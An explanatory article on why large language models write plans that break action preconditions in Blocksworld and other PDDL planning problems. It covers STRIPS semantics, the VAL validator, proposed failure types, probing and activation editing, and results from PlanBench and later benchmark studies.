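# Why language models break action preconditions in Blocksworld and other PDDL planning problems

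## Actions, preconditions and the ways a plan can break

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Its best-known exercise is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks on a table, one at a time, into the stacks the problem specifies. Researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that defines which actions exist, what each one requires and what each one changes. Classical planners are programs that read a PDDL description and search for a plan. A large language model can read the same description as text and write a plan word by word.

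Some plans that language models write contain a step that the hand could not carry out at that point, such as picking up a block with another block on top of it, or picking up a second block while still holding the first. A precondition is a fact that must be true before an action can go ahead, and a step whose preconditions do not all hold is a precondition violation. Earlier models struggled even with short plans, including those in PlanBench, a widely used set of test problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that the strongest recent models solve about as many competition problems as the best classical planners. Since language models can plan, we need to explain why a particular plan fails at a particular step.

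A language model might break a precondition for at least three reasons. It may represent the current positions of the blocks incorrectly, it may represent the rules incorrectly, or it may represent both correctly but still produce an action that does not depend on them as it should. Writing out the state after every step might fix the first problem and restating the rules might fix the second, but neither would necessarily help with the third.

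### States and actions

PDDL takes its idea of an action from STRIPS, a problem solver written for robot research at SRI. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, gave each action a name, preconditions and two lists of effects: an add list of statements that become true and a delete list of statements that stop being true. The lists addressed the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged. An earlier system treated planning as theorem proving and needed explicit axioms for this, such as one stating that an object stays where it is when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes listed only what an action affects and assumed that everything else remains true. This saves a lot of work, but the rule for an action leaves out most of the next state, so the person or program applying it has to carry the unmentioned facts forward.

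Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) kept this convention in *PDDL*, which defined the language for a planning competition. They replaced the separate delete list with negated effects, so an action that takes block a off block b has the effect (not (on a b)). They meant a PDDL description to express the "physics" of a domain and deliberately left out advice about which action to use when. The description is normally split into a domain file, which defines the kinds of fact and the actions, and a task file, which lists the objects, the facts true at the start and the goal.

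The definitions are short. Let F be the set of all facts that could be true in a given problem. A state s is the subset of F that is true at one moment, and any fact missing from s is false. Each action a has three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(a), the facts it adds, add(a), and the facts it deletes, del(a). The action is applicable in s when

pre(a) ⊆ s

and carrying it out then produces the new state

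s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

that is, the old state minus the deleted facts, plus the added ones. Refanidis and Vlahavas (2011), in *The GRT Planning System*, use this form and extend it to whole sequences: the state after n actions exists only if each action was applicable in the state that the earlier ones produced. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, add first and delete second. The two orders differ only for an action that both adds and deletes the same fact, and Blocksworld has none.

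Blocksworld has four actions and five kinds of fact. `on(x, y)` means block x is directly on block y, and `ontable(x)` means x is on the table. `holding(x)` means the hand is holding x, and `handempty` means the hand is empty. `clear(x)` means x has no block on it and is not in the hand.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pick-up(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty |
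| put-down(x) | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |

Pick-up applies only to a block on the table; lifting a block off another block requires unstack. Every action deletes exactly the facts it requires, so no action can immediately follow itself. Pick-up and unstack need the hand empty and leave it full, while put-down and stack need it full and leave it empty, so the name of the last action is enough to tell whether the hand is empty. It is harder to tell whether a block is clear, because that depends on what happened to other blocks, perhaps many steps earlier.

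A Blocksworld problem with n blocks has (n + 1)² possible facts and 2n² possible actions. That is 16 facts and 18 actions for three blocks, and 36 facts and 50 actions for five.

### A problem with three blocks

Suppose C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. Of the 18 conceivable actions, only unstacking C from A and picking up B are applicable at the start. Picking up B doesn't help reach the goal, but applicability doesn't depend on whether an action helps. The shortest correct plan has four steps.

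| Action | Preconditions, all true beforehand | State afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start | | on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
| unstack(C, A) | on(C, A), clear(C), handempty | ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B), holding(C) |
| put-down(C) | holding(C) | ontable(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
| pick-up(A) | clear(A), ontable(A), handempty | ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(B), clear(C), holding(A) |
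| stack(A, B) | holding(A), clear(B) | on(A, B), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(C), handempty |

The first step removes on(C, A), clear(C) and handempty from the state and adds holding(C) and clear(A). The facts about B, and the fact that A is on the table, remain because the action's effects don't include them. The final state contains on(A, B), so the plan meets the goal. It also contains five other facts that the goal doesn't specify.

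Now consider two plans that fail.

Plan 1 is pick-up(A), stack(A, B). It breaks at the first action. Picking up A requires clear(A), ontable(A) and handempty, but clear(A) is false in the starting state because C is on top of A.

Plan 2 is unstack(C, A), pick-up(A), stack(A, B). Its first step is valid and leads to the same state as in the correct plan. At the second step, A is clear and on the table, but the hand is holding C, so the precondition handempty is false. The plan lacks only put-down(C) between these two steps.

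Both plans go wrong at pick-up(A) and end with the same step, but the missing fact differs. The obstacle in plan 1 is part of the starting position, while plan 2 creates its own with its first step.

### What a validator reports

Researchers find such errors with a validator, most often VAL. Howey, Long and Fox first developed it for an international planning competition, where the organizers had several thousand plans to check (*VAL*, 2004). VAL takes a domain file, a problem file and one or more plans. For a simple sequential plan like those above, it starts from the initial state, tests the first action's preconditions and applies its effects. It repeats this for each later action, using the state the previous one produced, and tests the goal after the last action.

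In its plainest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. With more detailed output, it names the failed action and gives what Howey and colleagues call repair advice, a list of the facts that must change for the precondition to hold. For plan 1, the advice amounts to making clear(A) true at step 1, and for plan 2, to making handempty true at step 2. The advice doesn't include the action needed to make that change. For plan 2, the reader still has to work out that the hand should put C down rather than, for example, stack it on B, which would free the hand but spoil the goal.

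Only the first violation in a plan has a clear meaning. The update formula applies only to applicable actions, so the rules define no next state after a violation, and any later verdicts depend on an arbitrary choice about how to continue. In plan 1, if the checker skips the impossible pick-up, the hand stays empty and stack(A, B) counts as a second violation because the hand isn't holding A. If the checker applies the effects of the pick-up anyway, holding(A) becomes true, stack(A, B) passes and the final state satisfies the goal, even though it lists A as clear with C still on top of it. Applying the effects anyway in plan 2 leaves the hand holding two blocks at once. VAL's download page, King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, lists an option that continues past an unmet precondition, and notes that the plan still counts as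 failed. This option is useful for debugging, but for explaining errors, a count of all the violations in a plan mixes the original mistake with its consequences.

A plan with no violations is executable. If it also ends in a state that satisfies the goal, it is successful. In the three-block problem, picking up B and putting it down again is executable but achieves nothing, and the same is true of the empty plan. Researchers use "valid" for either property. Howey and colleagues call a plan valid when it is executable and meets the goal, and Corrêa and colleagues also count only plans that solve the task. Refanidis and Vlahavas use the word for any plan that can run from the initial state. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, also use it for plans with no inapplicable action. When they tested one of their models on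 problems with six blocks, an average of 72 percent of its plans were valid in that sense, but none reached the goal.

### Three explanations for one violation

VAL's report on plan 2 is the same whatever led the model to write it. The validator has access to the plan and the formal rules and to nothing else, so it locates the fault without explaining it. The explanations to be separated are these:

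- A **rule failure** is a violation that occurs because the model has an action's preconditions or effects wrong.
- A **state-tracking failure** occurs because the model's representation of the current state is wrong. State tracking means keeping the set of true facts up to date as actions change it.
- A **readout failure** occurs although the model represents the state correctly, because the action it produces does not depend on that state as it should.

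In most experiments the prompt contains the rules, so missing information rarely explains why a model breaks one. More likely, the model misapplies the rules or falls back on the everyday meaning of the words. For example, a person who hears "take C off A" may well picture C ending up on the table.

A model can track state without keeping a running list of facts. Núñez-Molina and colleagues describe a way to check each precondition by finding the most recent earlier action that affected that fact. The precondition holds if that action added the fact and fails if it deleted it. If no earlier action affected the fact, its value comes from the starting state. In plan 2, the last action to affect handempty before pick-up(A) is unstack(C, A), which deleted it, so pick-up(A) cannot be applied. They built this procedure into a single-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind current language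 models, with one attention head (a component that draws information from earlier positions in the text) for each possible fact. They proved that with the right parameters it separates consistent from inconsistent action sequences without error. Their attention mechanism favors the most recent match and is not the one that standard language models use, so the proof does not carry over to those models. It does show that a network can judge applicability without storing a complete state. A look-up that finds the wrong earlier action gives the wrong value for a fact, which is a state-tracking failure.

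Plan 1 fails at its first action, when the current state is still the starting state given in the prompt. A state-tracking failure here would have to be a misreading of that state, perhaps because the prompt lists the clear blocks and only implies that A is covered by leaving it out. In that case, the model should represent A as clear and say so when asked. If state-tracking failures usually come from updating the state, first-step violations like this one should be uncommon compared with violations deep in a plan. Under a rule failure, the model would represent C as sitting on A but omit clear(x) from the preconditions for pick-up(x), and it should try to pick up covered blocks in other problems too. On the readout explanation, the model represents A as covered and can state the rule, but still writes pick-up(A). The goal might well make this error more likely, since on(A, B) names A and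 plan 1 would work if actions had no preconditions.

In plan 2 the model clears A first, so it is less likely to be overlooking the clear(x) requirement. If the failure is in state tracking, the model should represent the hand as empty after unstack(C, A), even though it can correctly state what unstacking does. Such violations should become more frequent with increases in factors the rules don't mention, such as plan length or the number of blocks. If the failure is in readout, the model should represent the hand as full and pick up A anyway. If the model has a rule wrong, it may represent the state correctly but not treat handempty as a precondition of picking up, or it may misunderstand the effects of unstacking and treat C as already on the table.

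A model with the wrong effects for unstack will also represent the wrong state, so an experimenter who looks only at the represented state will find handempty wrongly marked as true and may blame state tracking. The experimenter can't tell the two causes apart from a single broken plan. A wrong effect should corrupt the state after every unstack, even in very short plans, whereas a tracking failure should occur only some of the time.

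Readout failure also covers two different situations. In the first, the network encodes both the rule and the fact that the hand is full, but doesn't combine them before it outputs the action. In the second, the network computes that pick-up(A) is inapplicable but outputs it anyway. Prompting the model to check each action might help in the first case, but it would add little in the second, where the network already computes the answer without using it.

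The simplest way to look for any of these is to ask the model whether A is clear, what picking up requires, or whether pick-up(A) is possible now. A correct answer is useful but not conclusive, because the question directs the model's computation to A and writing a plan may not. Some models write out the state after each step as they plan, and a program can compare that written state with the true one. If the written state is wrong and the next action fits it but not the true state, this suggests a tracking error or a wrong effect. If the written state is correct but the next action is inapplicable, this suggests a readout error or a wrong precondition. When the model writes only the plan, the remaining evidence is inside the network.

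### Activations, probes and edits

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has a hidden activation, a vector of typically thousands of numbers computed from the previous layer's vectors for that token and earlier ones. A token's vector at the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. The earlier steps of a plan can influence the next action only through these vectors. If a model represents the hand as full after writing unstack(C, A), the activations at or after those tokens must differ from what they would have been with an empty hand. The numbers have no labels, however, so nobody can read "holding(C)" off them directly.

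A linear probe is a simple classifier that experimenters train to predict a fact from a hidden activation. In the usual form, logistic regression, the probe multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a learned weight, sums the products and turns the total into a probability that the fact is true: p = σ(w · h + b), where w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. PDDL suits this method because its rules give the correct value of every fact at every step. Emami and colleagues cut plans off at a random step, appended each possible next action in turn, applicable or not, and averaged the activations over that action's tokens. They then trained some probes to predict whether the action was applicable and others to predict whether a given fact was true after it. Probes must be tested on examples kept out of their training, and accuracy is a poor measure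 of how well they do. In the three-block starting state, 16 of the 18 actions are inapplicable, so a probe that always answered "inapplicable" would be right 89 percent of the time. The same probe would score zero on F1, which combines the proportion of actions marked applicable that really are applicable with the proportion of applicable actions that the probe finds, so Emami and colleagues report F1.

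A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have picked up something that merely correlates with the fact. Since the hand is full after every pick-up and every unstack, a probe can score perfectly on handempty by detecting the name of the last action, even if the network doesn't track the hand. Success on clear(A) is more informative for that reason. A probe may fail because the network encodes the fact in a form that no linear classifier can extract, or looks it up only when an action requires it. A probe can explain a particular violation only if someone applies it at the step where the plan breaks, because high scores on executable plans don't show what the activations encoded in the plans that failed.

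Activation editing tests whether the model uses the facts that probes detect. The experimenter runs the model, changes a hidden activation partway through the computation, lets the remaining layers finish and compares the output with that of an unedited run. One method shifts the activation along the direction that a probe has found for a fact, far enough to flip the probe's output. Another copies in the activation from a run on a different problem in which the fact had the other value. In plan 2, one could edit the activations after unstack(C, A) so that they encode an empty hand. If the model's next action depends on that fact as the rules require, pick-up(A) should become more probable and put-down(C) less. If the probe's output flips but the action probabilities don't change, the model was probably not using the information the probe detected, as one would expect in a readout failure.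 Emami and colleagues did not run such a test, so their probes alone cannot show whether the encoded facts affect the model's choice of action. A large enough edit in any direction will disturb the output, so a convincing experiment also tries random edits of the same size and checks that the model still writes sensible actions after an edit. An edit that has no effect may have missed a second copy of the same fact elsewhere in the network.

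## What validators found in plans by earlier models

The first large studies of planning by language models examined only finished plans. Researchers gave a model a problem, translated its answer into PDDL and ran VAL on the result. VAL's verdicts don't identify the cause of any single violation, but some explanations fit the patterns across many plans better than others.

### PlanBench and GPT-4

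Many of these studies use problems from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023). Its main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. In a second domain, Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities.

The prompt states the rules in English and gives one solved problem, with a marker at the end of the plan, followed by a new problem. A program takes the model's text up to the marker, matches each line to an action and its blocks, and passes the result to VAL. If the program can't extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong. Any plan that runs and reaches the goal counts as right, however long it is. In one sample problem, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. It first moved the red block from a blue one to the table, so its plan took six steps when four were enough, but the plan still passed.

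Writing plans is only one of eight tasks in PlanBench. GPT-4, the strongest model the group tested, had these scores on Blocksworld:

| Task | What the model had to produce | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan generation | a plan that reaches the goal | 206 of 600 |
| Cost-optimal planning | a plan with the lowest possible cost | 198 of 600 |
| Plan verification | a verdict on a given plan, with a reason if the plan fails | 352 of 600 |
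| Plan execution | the state after a given sequence of applicable actions | 191 of 600 |
| Replanning | a new plan after an unexpected change | 289 of 600 |
| Plan generalization | a plan that extends the pattern of the worked example | 141 of 500 |
| Plan reuse | a plan that matches the opening steps of the worked example | 392 of 600 |
| Goal reformulation | a plan for the worked example's goal, stated differently | 348 to 522 of 600 |

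Plan execution comes closest to a direct test of state tracking, since the model doesn't have to choose any actions. GPT-4 gave the right final state only 32 percent of the time, which suggests that it often lost track. But a single wrong fact makes the whole state wrong. A typical four-block state contains about eight true facts, and a model that got each one right 87 percent of the time, independently, would get all eight right in about a third of cases. The score is also close to the 34 percent for plan generation, but totals for separate tasks can't show whether errors in state tracking caused the planning failures. To support that, one would need to know whether GPT-4 mispredicted the state at the steps where its own plans broke.

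In the plan verification task, the model had to identify either the first action that could not be carried out, along with at least one of its unmet preconditions, or a goal that the plan did not achieve. GPT-4 did this correctly more often than it wrote a correct plan. It may therefore have been able to catch some of its own precondition violations if asked, although the test used plans it had not written.

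A companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), varied the prompt. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 problems, about as many as with one. When the same rules and problems appeared in PDDL instead of English, it solved only 75 with an example and 106 without. The English and PDDL prompts contained equivalent information, so missing facts or rules alone don't explain GPT-4's failures. When the researchers swapped the worked example for a different one, InstructGPT-3, an older model, did worse on problems it had already solved. They took this as a sign that it was matching patterns in the prompt instead of building a model of the domain. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems helped more, but it still solved only 122 of the 600.

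The researchers also tried a prompt aimed at state tracking. Its worked example gave the current state, the reason the action was applicable and the resulting state for every step, and GPT-4 had to answer in the same format. It solved 214 problems, eight more than with the ordinary example. If GPT-4 mostly failed because it lost track of the blocks, and writing out the state had fixed that, the gain should have been much larger. GPT-4 may have written wrong states, or it may have written correct ones and then chosen actions that did not fit them.

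People make the same kind of mistake. The researchers gave Blocksworld problems to 147 participants, some of whom saw a plan suggested by GPT-4. Of the 36 who failed, 35 submitted a plan that could not be carried out, and one submitted an executable plan that missed the goal. In the first group of 50, who saw no suggestions, 39 succeeded.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem in hidden text before answering, solved 587 of the 600 problems, or 97.8 percent. The best earlier model, Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 376. The shortest solutions to these problems take 2 to 16 steps. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6 percent, mostly ones with solutions shorter than 28 steps. It also wrote full plans for 54 of 100 problems whose goals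 the researchers had made impossible. Because o1-preview didn't always follow the required format, the researchers used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to translate its plans into PDDL, and this step could have introduced or repaired errors.

Later models solve nearly all of the original set. GPT-4's failures on it are now useful mainly as a record of how one generation of models went wrong, and they are among the few failures that researchers have re-scored to find out why they happened.

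### Re-scoring GPT-4's plans under looser rules

Planning programs often estimate the distance to a goal by solving a simplified version of the problem, called a relaxation. In the companion study, Valmeekam and colleagues used two such relaxations to examine GPT-4's failures.

Delete relaxation keeps every precondition but ignores the facts that actions delete. The update rule becomes

s′ = s ∪ add(a),

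so a fact that is true once stays true for the rest of the plan. Precondition relaxation treats every action as applicable and applies its normal effects, including deletions. The researchers scored the plans under each relaxation separately and then under both together.

The two faulty plans from the three-block problem show how these differ. At the start, C is on A and B is on the table. The goal is to have A on B.

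| Rules | Plan 1: pick-up(A), stack(A, B) | Plan 2: unstack(C, A), pick-up(A), stack(A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | fails at step 1: A is not clear | fails at step 2: the hand is not empty |
| Deletions ignored | fails at step 1: A is not clear | passes |
| Preconditions ignored | passes | passes |
| Both ignored | passes | passes |

In plan 2, the hand is empty at the start, and unstacking C deletes handempty. If deletions are ignored, handempty stays true while clear(A) and holding(C) become true, so the hand can pick up A while still holding C. Ignoring deletions does not help plan 1, because nothing has made A clear before the first step. That plan passes only when preconditions are ignored.

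More of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans passed as the rules became looser, but about 39 percent still failed with both preconditions and delete effects ignored. Under these relaxations, every action can run and no fact is removed, so a well-formed plan can fail only if part of the goal was false at the start and no step adds it. In Blocksworld, only stack(A, B) adds on(A, B), so a plan that misses this goal must have omitted that action. Such plans may also violate preconditions, but repairing those violations alone would not have made them succeed. GPT-4 failed on 66 percent of problems with the ordinary one-example prompt. If the 39 percent figure applies there, more than half of its failed plans lacked an action that the goal required.

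Valmeekam and colleagues divided the failures only into plans that could not run and plans that ran but missed the goal. Any further diagnosis has to be inferred from how delete relaxation works. If a step fails under the normal rules but passes when deletions are ignored, the missing fact must have been true earlier, and some step must have removed it. The model may have failed to register the deletion, but a rule failure or a readout failure could equally have produced plan 2. Delete relaxation therefore shows whether the missing fact was true earlier, but it doesn't identify the cause of the violation.

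Delete relaxation is more useful for ruling out one cause of a violation. If the violation persists when deletions are ignored, the missing fact was never true, so the model can't have gone wrong by missing its removal. It could still have made a different tracking error. In the plan unstack(C, A), pick-up(C), for example, the second step requires C to be on the table, where it has never been, so the violation survives delete relaxation. A model might write this plan because it wrongly added ontable(C) when tracking the state, or because it treats unstacking a block as putting it on the table.

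The relaxations also have a practical limit because they score whole plans, so a plan with one violation of each kind looks the same as a plan with only the kind that persists under relaxation. A better diagnostic would take only the first violation in each plan and check whether the missing fact had been true at any earlier point. It would have to exclude malformed actions. In the companion study's relaxed scoring, an action with the wrong number of objects still made a plan inexecutable, although that error has nothing to do with preconditions.

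### Violations at the first action

Plan 1 fails before anything has moved. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) found that this is the most common way for a plan to fail. The first version, from August 2025, tested 14 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o4-mini, on Blocksworld and Logistics. A revision in October 2026 tested eight newer models on five problem sets: an easier and a harder Blocksworld set, Logistics, Elevator and Satellite. Both versions used four kinds of prompt adapted from PlanBench: English with a worked example, English without one, English with written states, and PDDL with an example.

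Besides the success rate, they measured how closely each plan resembled a correct reference plan and how many edits would turn one into the other. The most relevant measure here is the last executable action (LEA). In the revised version, it is the number of steps that run before the first violation, divided by the length of the plan. It ranges from 0, when the first action fails, to 1, when the whole plan is executable. On average, 3.55 actions per plan could be carried out, while the shortest correct plans averaged 9.47 actions.

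In the revised version, the first action failed in 58.3 percent of invalid plans, or 38.9 percent of all plans. Invalid plans include those that ran to the end but missed the goal. Judging by the averages for each domain, about half of all plans contained a violation, so roughly three quarters of those plans failed at the first action.

Armony and colleagues found no clear evidence that the models tracked the state while writing their plans, but the first-action figure only weakly supports that conclusion. As with plan 1, a model at the first step can misread the starting state but can't yet have updated it wrongly. A model that read the prompt correctly but never updated its picture of the blocks would show the opposite pattern, doing well at the first step and getting worse as the true state moved away from the one in the prompt.

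They also claimed more broadly that the models produce plausible-looking actions without working through the consequences. First-step failures fit this claim better, since the goal alone could prompt a step like pick-up(A). They found no clear trend in the quality of actions from the beginning of a plan to the end, which is evidence against errors building up during planning. However, they graded quality by comparing each action with the reference plan, so an applicable action can score badly if the reference plan does something else. The rate of precondition violations could therefore still change over the course of a plan.

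How surprising is it that so many violations come first? Suppose that every step has the same chance e of being the first violation, provided that no earlier step has failed. In a plan of n steps, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. The share of violating plans that break at step one is then

e / (1 − (1 − e)ⁿ).

With e = 0.1 and n = 10, this is 0.1 / 0.651, or about 15 percent. The share is higher for shorter plans, reaching 53 percent for two steps, so a mixture of lengths would raise the average somewhat. But for three quarters of the violations to fall at the first of ten steps, e would have to be about 0.75, and almost no ten-step plan would then run to the end. About half of the plans in the study did, so a single constant error rate can't explain both figures.

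Many plans can break at the first step even if that step is no harder than the others, because problems differ in difficulty. A model may fail almost at once on some and hardly ever on others. Suppose that the error rate per step, e, is 0.9 for 40 percent of problems and 0.02 for the other 60 percent, and that all plans have ten steps. Then 37 percent of plans break at the first action and 49 percent contain no violation, close to what Armony and colleagues observed. The error rate is constant within each plan, and the first step stands out only because 90 percent of the plans for the harder problems break there.

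In some groups of the detailed results, success seems to depend more on the prompt than on the problem. On the harder Blocksworld set, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time when the prompt used PDDL or asked for written states. With the two plain English prompts, they never succeeded, and almost every plan failed at the first action. GPT 6 Sol had no trouble with the same kinds of prompt on the easier set. It's hard to believe that a model that can solve all of these problems can't make a legal first move when it reads them in English, especially since GPT-4 solved a third of PlanBench's problems that way.

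Three models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had identical averages on every measure for one of these prompts. Perhaps they all wrote the same sensible plans, and the checker tested them against the wrong problems or mixed up the names of the blocks. This is a guess from the pattern of scores, but an error in the prompt or the checker seems more likely than three models failing in exactly the same way.

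The effect on the headline figure could be large. Models failed almost immediately in five of the 20 combinations of problem set and prompt: the two plain English prompts on the harder Blocksworld set and all three English prompts on Logistics. If each combination contributed the same number of plans, these five would account for about 25 of the 38.9 percentage points. Leaving them out would reduce the first-action share of violating plans from about three quarters to a little over half, which is still far above 15 percent. The 2025 version found the same pattern without these near-zero scores. Its Blocksworld success rates for the plain English prompts were around 30 percent, yet the first action failed in more than half of all plans from the weaker models and in most of the stronger models' plans that weren't fully executable.

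Malformed output is another possible source of early failures. Armony and colleagues discarded 5,479 of 16,000 outputs because the model gave no answer, ran out of time or wrote something their program couldn't parse. These outputs don't inflate the 58.3 percent figure, which covers only the remaining two thirds. An action can also parse but name a block that doesn't exist. The LEA score has no separate category for this error, so at the start of a plan it would look like an ordinary first-step violation. Invented action names were probably rare, at least in older models. In the companion study to PlanBench, Valmeekam and colleagues found that the models used only the actions listed in the prompt.

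A worked example in the paper by Armony and colleagues suggests a simpler cause for some of these failures, which is confusion between two actions. The model's plan opens with `pick-up(C)`, while the reference plan opens by unstacking C from another block. The everyday phrase "pick up" covers both actions, so the model may know where C is but have the rule wrong, or it may know the rule but fall back on the ordinary meaning. If the missing fact in most first-step violations were `ontable`, this confusion would be the likely explanation. If it were `clear`, as in plan 1, researchers would look instead for a misread starting state or a goal that leads the model to choose a covered block. VAL already reports the missing fact for each failed step, so researchers could count these cases in plans they have already checked.

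## How frontier models do on competition-sized problems

The PlanBench problems that GPT-4 failed have at most five blocks. Corrêa and colleagues gave models much larger tasks, the size of those in the 2023 International Planning Competition. They took eight domains from the competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, so the models had probably not seen these tasks in training. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks. Other domains involve elevators, delivery trucks, planetary rovers and robots that paint floor tiles.

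Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools. Its prompt contained the PDDL domain and task files, solved examples from two other domains, and a checklist with a reminder that every action must be applicable in the state where it is applied. VAL checked every plan. Corrêa and colleagues gave the same tasks to three classical planners, including LAMA, with limits of half an hour and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

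Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 four months later. The main difference between them is probably that GPT-5, like o1-preview, reasons before it answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the newest model in the study, so today's best models may well do better.

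The results differ widely between domains. In Spanner, where an agent collects tools and tightens nuts, GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks and LAMA solved 15. LAMA did better in Rovers, where it solved 34 tasks and GPT-5 solved 14, and in Blocksworld, where it solved 28 and GPT-5 solved 21.

### What long correct plans rule out

Some of the models' correct plans had more than 200 steps, several had more than 500, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. But in the 2025 version of the study by Armony and colleagues, only the first 2.65 actions of a plan were executable on average. If GPT-5 broke preconditions at a constant rate per step, that rate would have to be below 0.18 percent, or about one violation in 580 steps, to give it even a 5 percent chance of writing 1,729 applicable actions in a row.

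A plan with hundreds of steps uses the same few actions many times, so a wrong precondition or effect would soon cause a violation. Models that write correct plans of this length must therefore have the rules right, at least for those tasks. The general claim that language models cannot track state or respect preconditions can no longer be defended. They may still lose track of the state sometimes, and we can't tell how often from a long correct plan.

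In Blocksworld, a long plan may also require less state tracking than its length suggests. A model can take every tower apart, put each block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. While it takes the towers apart, alternating between unstack and put-down ensures that the hand is empty before each unstack and holding a block before each put-down. Once all the blocks are on the table, every block is clear, and the model needs only the goal to choose the next action.

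In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems they had built, for which they could calculate the length of the shortest plan. In the set called High Towers, the model had to reach one target block in one of 12 towers up to about 1,000 blocks high. Removing each block above the target takes two actions, an unstack and a put-down. Gemini 3 Pro solved 13 of the 48 problems, always with the shortest possible plan, and the longest of these plans had 619 steps.

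The updates in such a plan are simple, but working out the order of the blocks is hard because the prompt lists the starting facts in scrambled order. To write the 619-step plan, the model had to work out which block sits on which about 300 times without a mistake. Bohnet and colleagues distinguish simulation, in which the model updates facts as actions change them, from scripting, in which it repeats a fixed pattern. They favor simulation but don't rule out scripting. Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 tokens of reasoning per step of the shortest plan, which fits either account. The one example of its reasoning that they print looks more like scripting, because the model lists the seven blocks above one goal block and the three above another, then writes alternating unstack and put-down actions.

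Two other sets, with many goal blocks, support the same conclusion. In Harvest, each tower contains one goal block, so the model can clear the towers one by one and then build the goal tower. It solved 14 of 43 problems, nine of them with the shortest plan. In Interleaved Harvest, each tower contains two goal blocks, and the shortest plan puts some blocks directly onto the goal tower while others are still buried. The model solved 18 of 50, but only five with the shortest plan. The other correct plans were typically 25 to 35 percent longer than the shortest, as one would expect if the model fell back on a safe but wasteful routine. These counts come from the appendix; the main text gives a success rate of about 58 percent for both sets.

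### Replacing the names

Corrêa and colleagues also ran every task with the names of all actions, facts and objects replaced by random strings. This leaves the rules and the solutions unchanged, so it makes no difference to LAMA. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 245 solved tasks to 231, and GPT-5 from 205 to 152. The first version of the study, from November 2025, gives separate Blocksworld scores for three models:

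| Solver | All 360 tasks | All 360, renamed | Blocksworld (45) | Blocksworld, renamed (45) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 28 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | 21 | 28 |

After the renaming, DeepSeek R1 lost most of its ability to solve Blocksworld tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved seven more. Across all domains, Gemini 2.5 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks. The extra reasoning may have more than made up for the loss of meaningful names, which would mean that some of its failures on the original tasks came from too little reasoning. Each task was attempted only once, so part of the gain could also be luck.

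Replacing a domain's names with random strings leaves its structure intact. Corrêa and colleagues found that a model could recognize some of the renamed domains, presumably from the pattern of preconditions and effects. A model that recognizes Blocksworld can apply a strategy it learned in training, as long as it doesn't mix up the new names. Success on a renamed task is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model planned from the written rules alone.

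Bohnet and colleagues renamed the table a root node, the hand a transfer node and a clear block a leaf. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as with the original names, solving 14 High Towers problems instead of 13, and one of its correct plans on another set had 1,284 steps. The new names are unfamiliar for Blocksworld but still meaningful, so this is a milder test than using random strings.

Renaming helps diagnose failures because it doesn't change the number of blocks or the length of the shortest plan. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, on 40 small Blocksworld tasks with increasing shares of the action and fact names replaced. The model never declined to answer. It solved 27 tasks with the original names, 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all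 of them.

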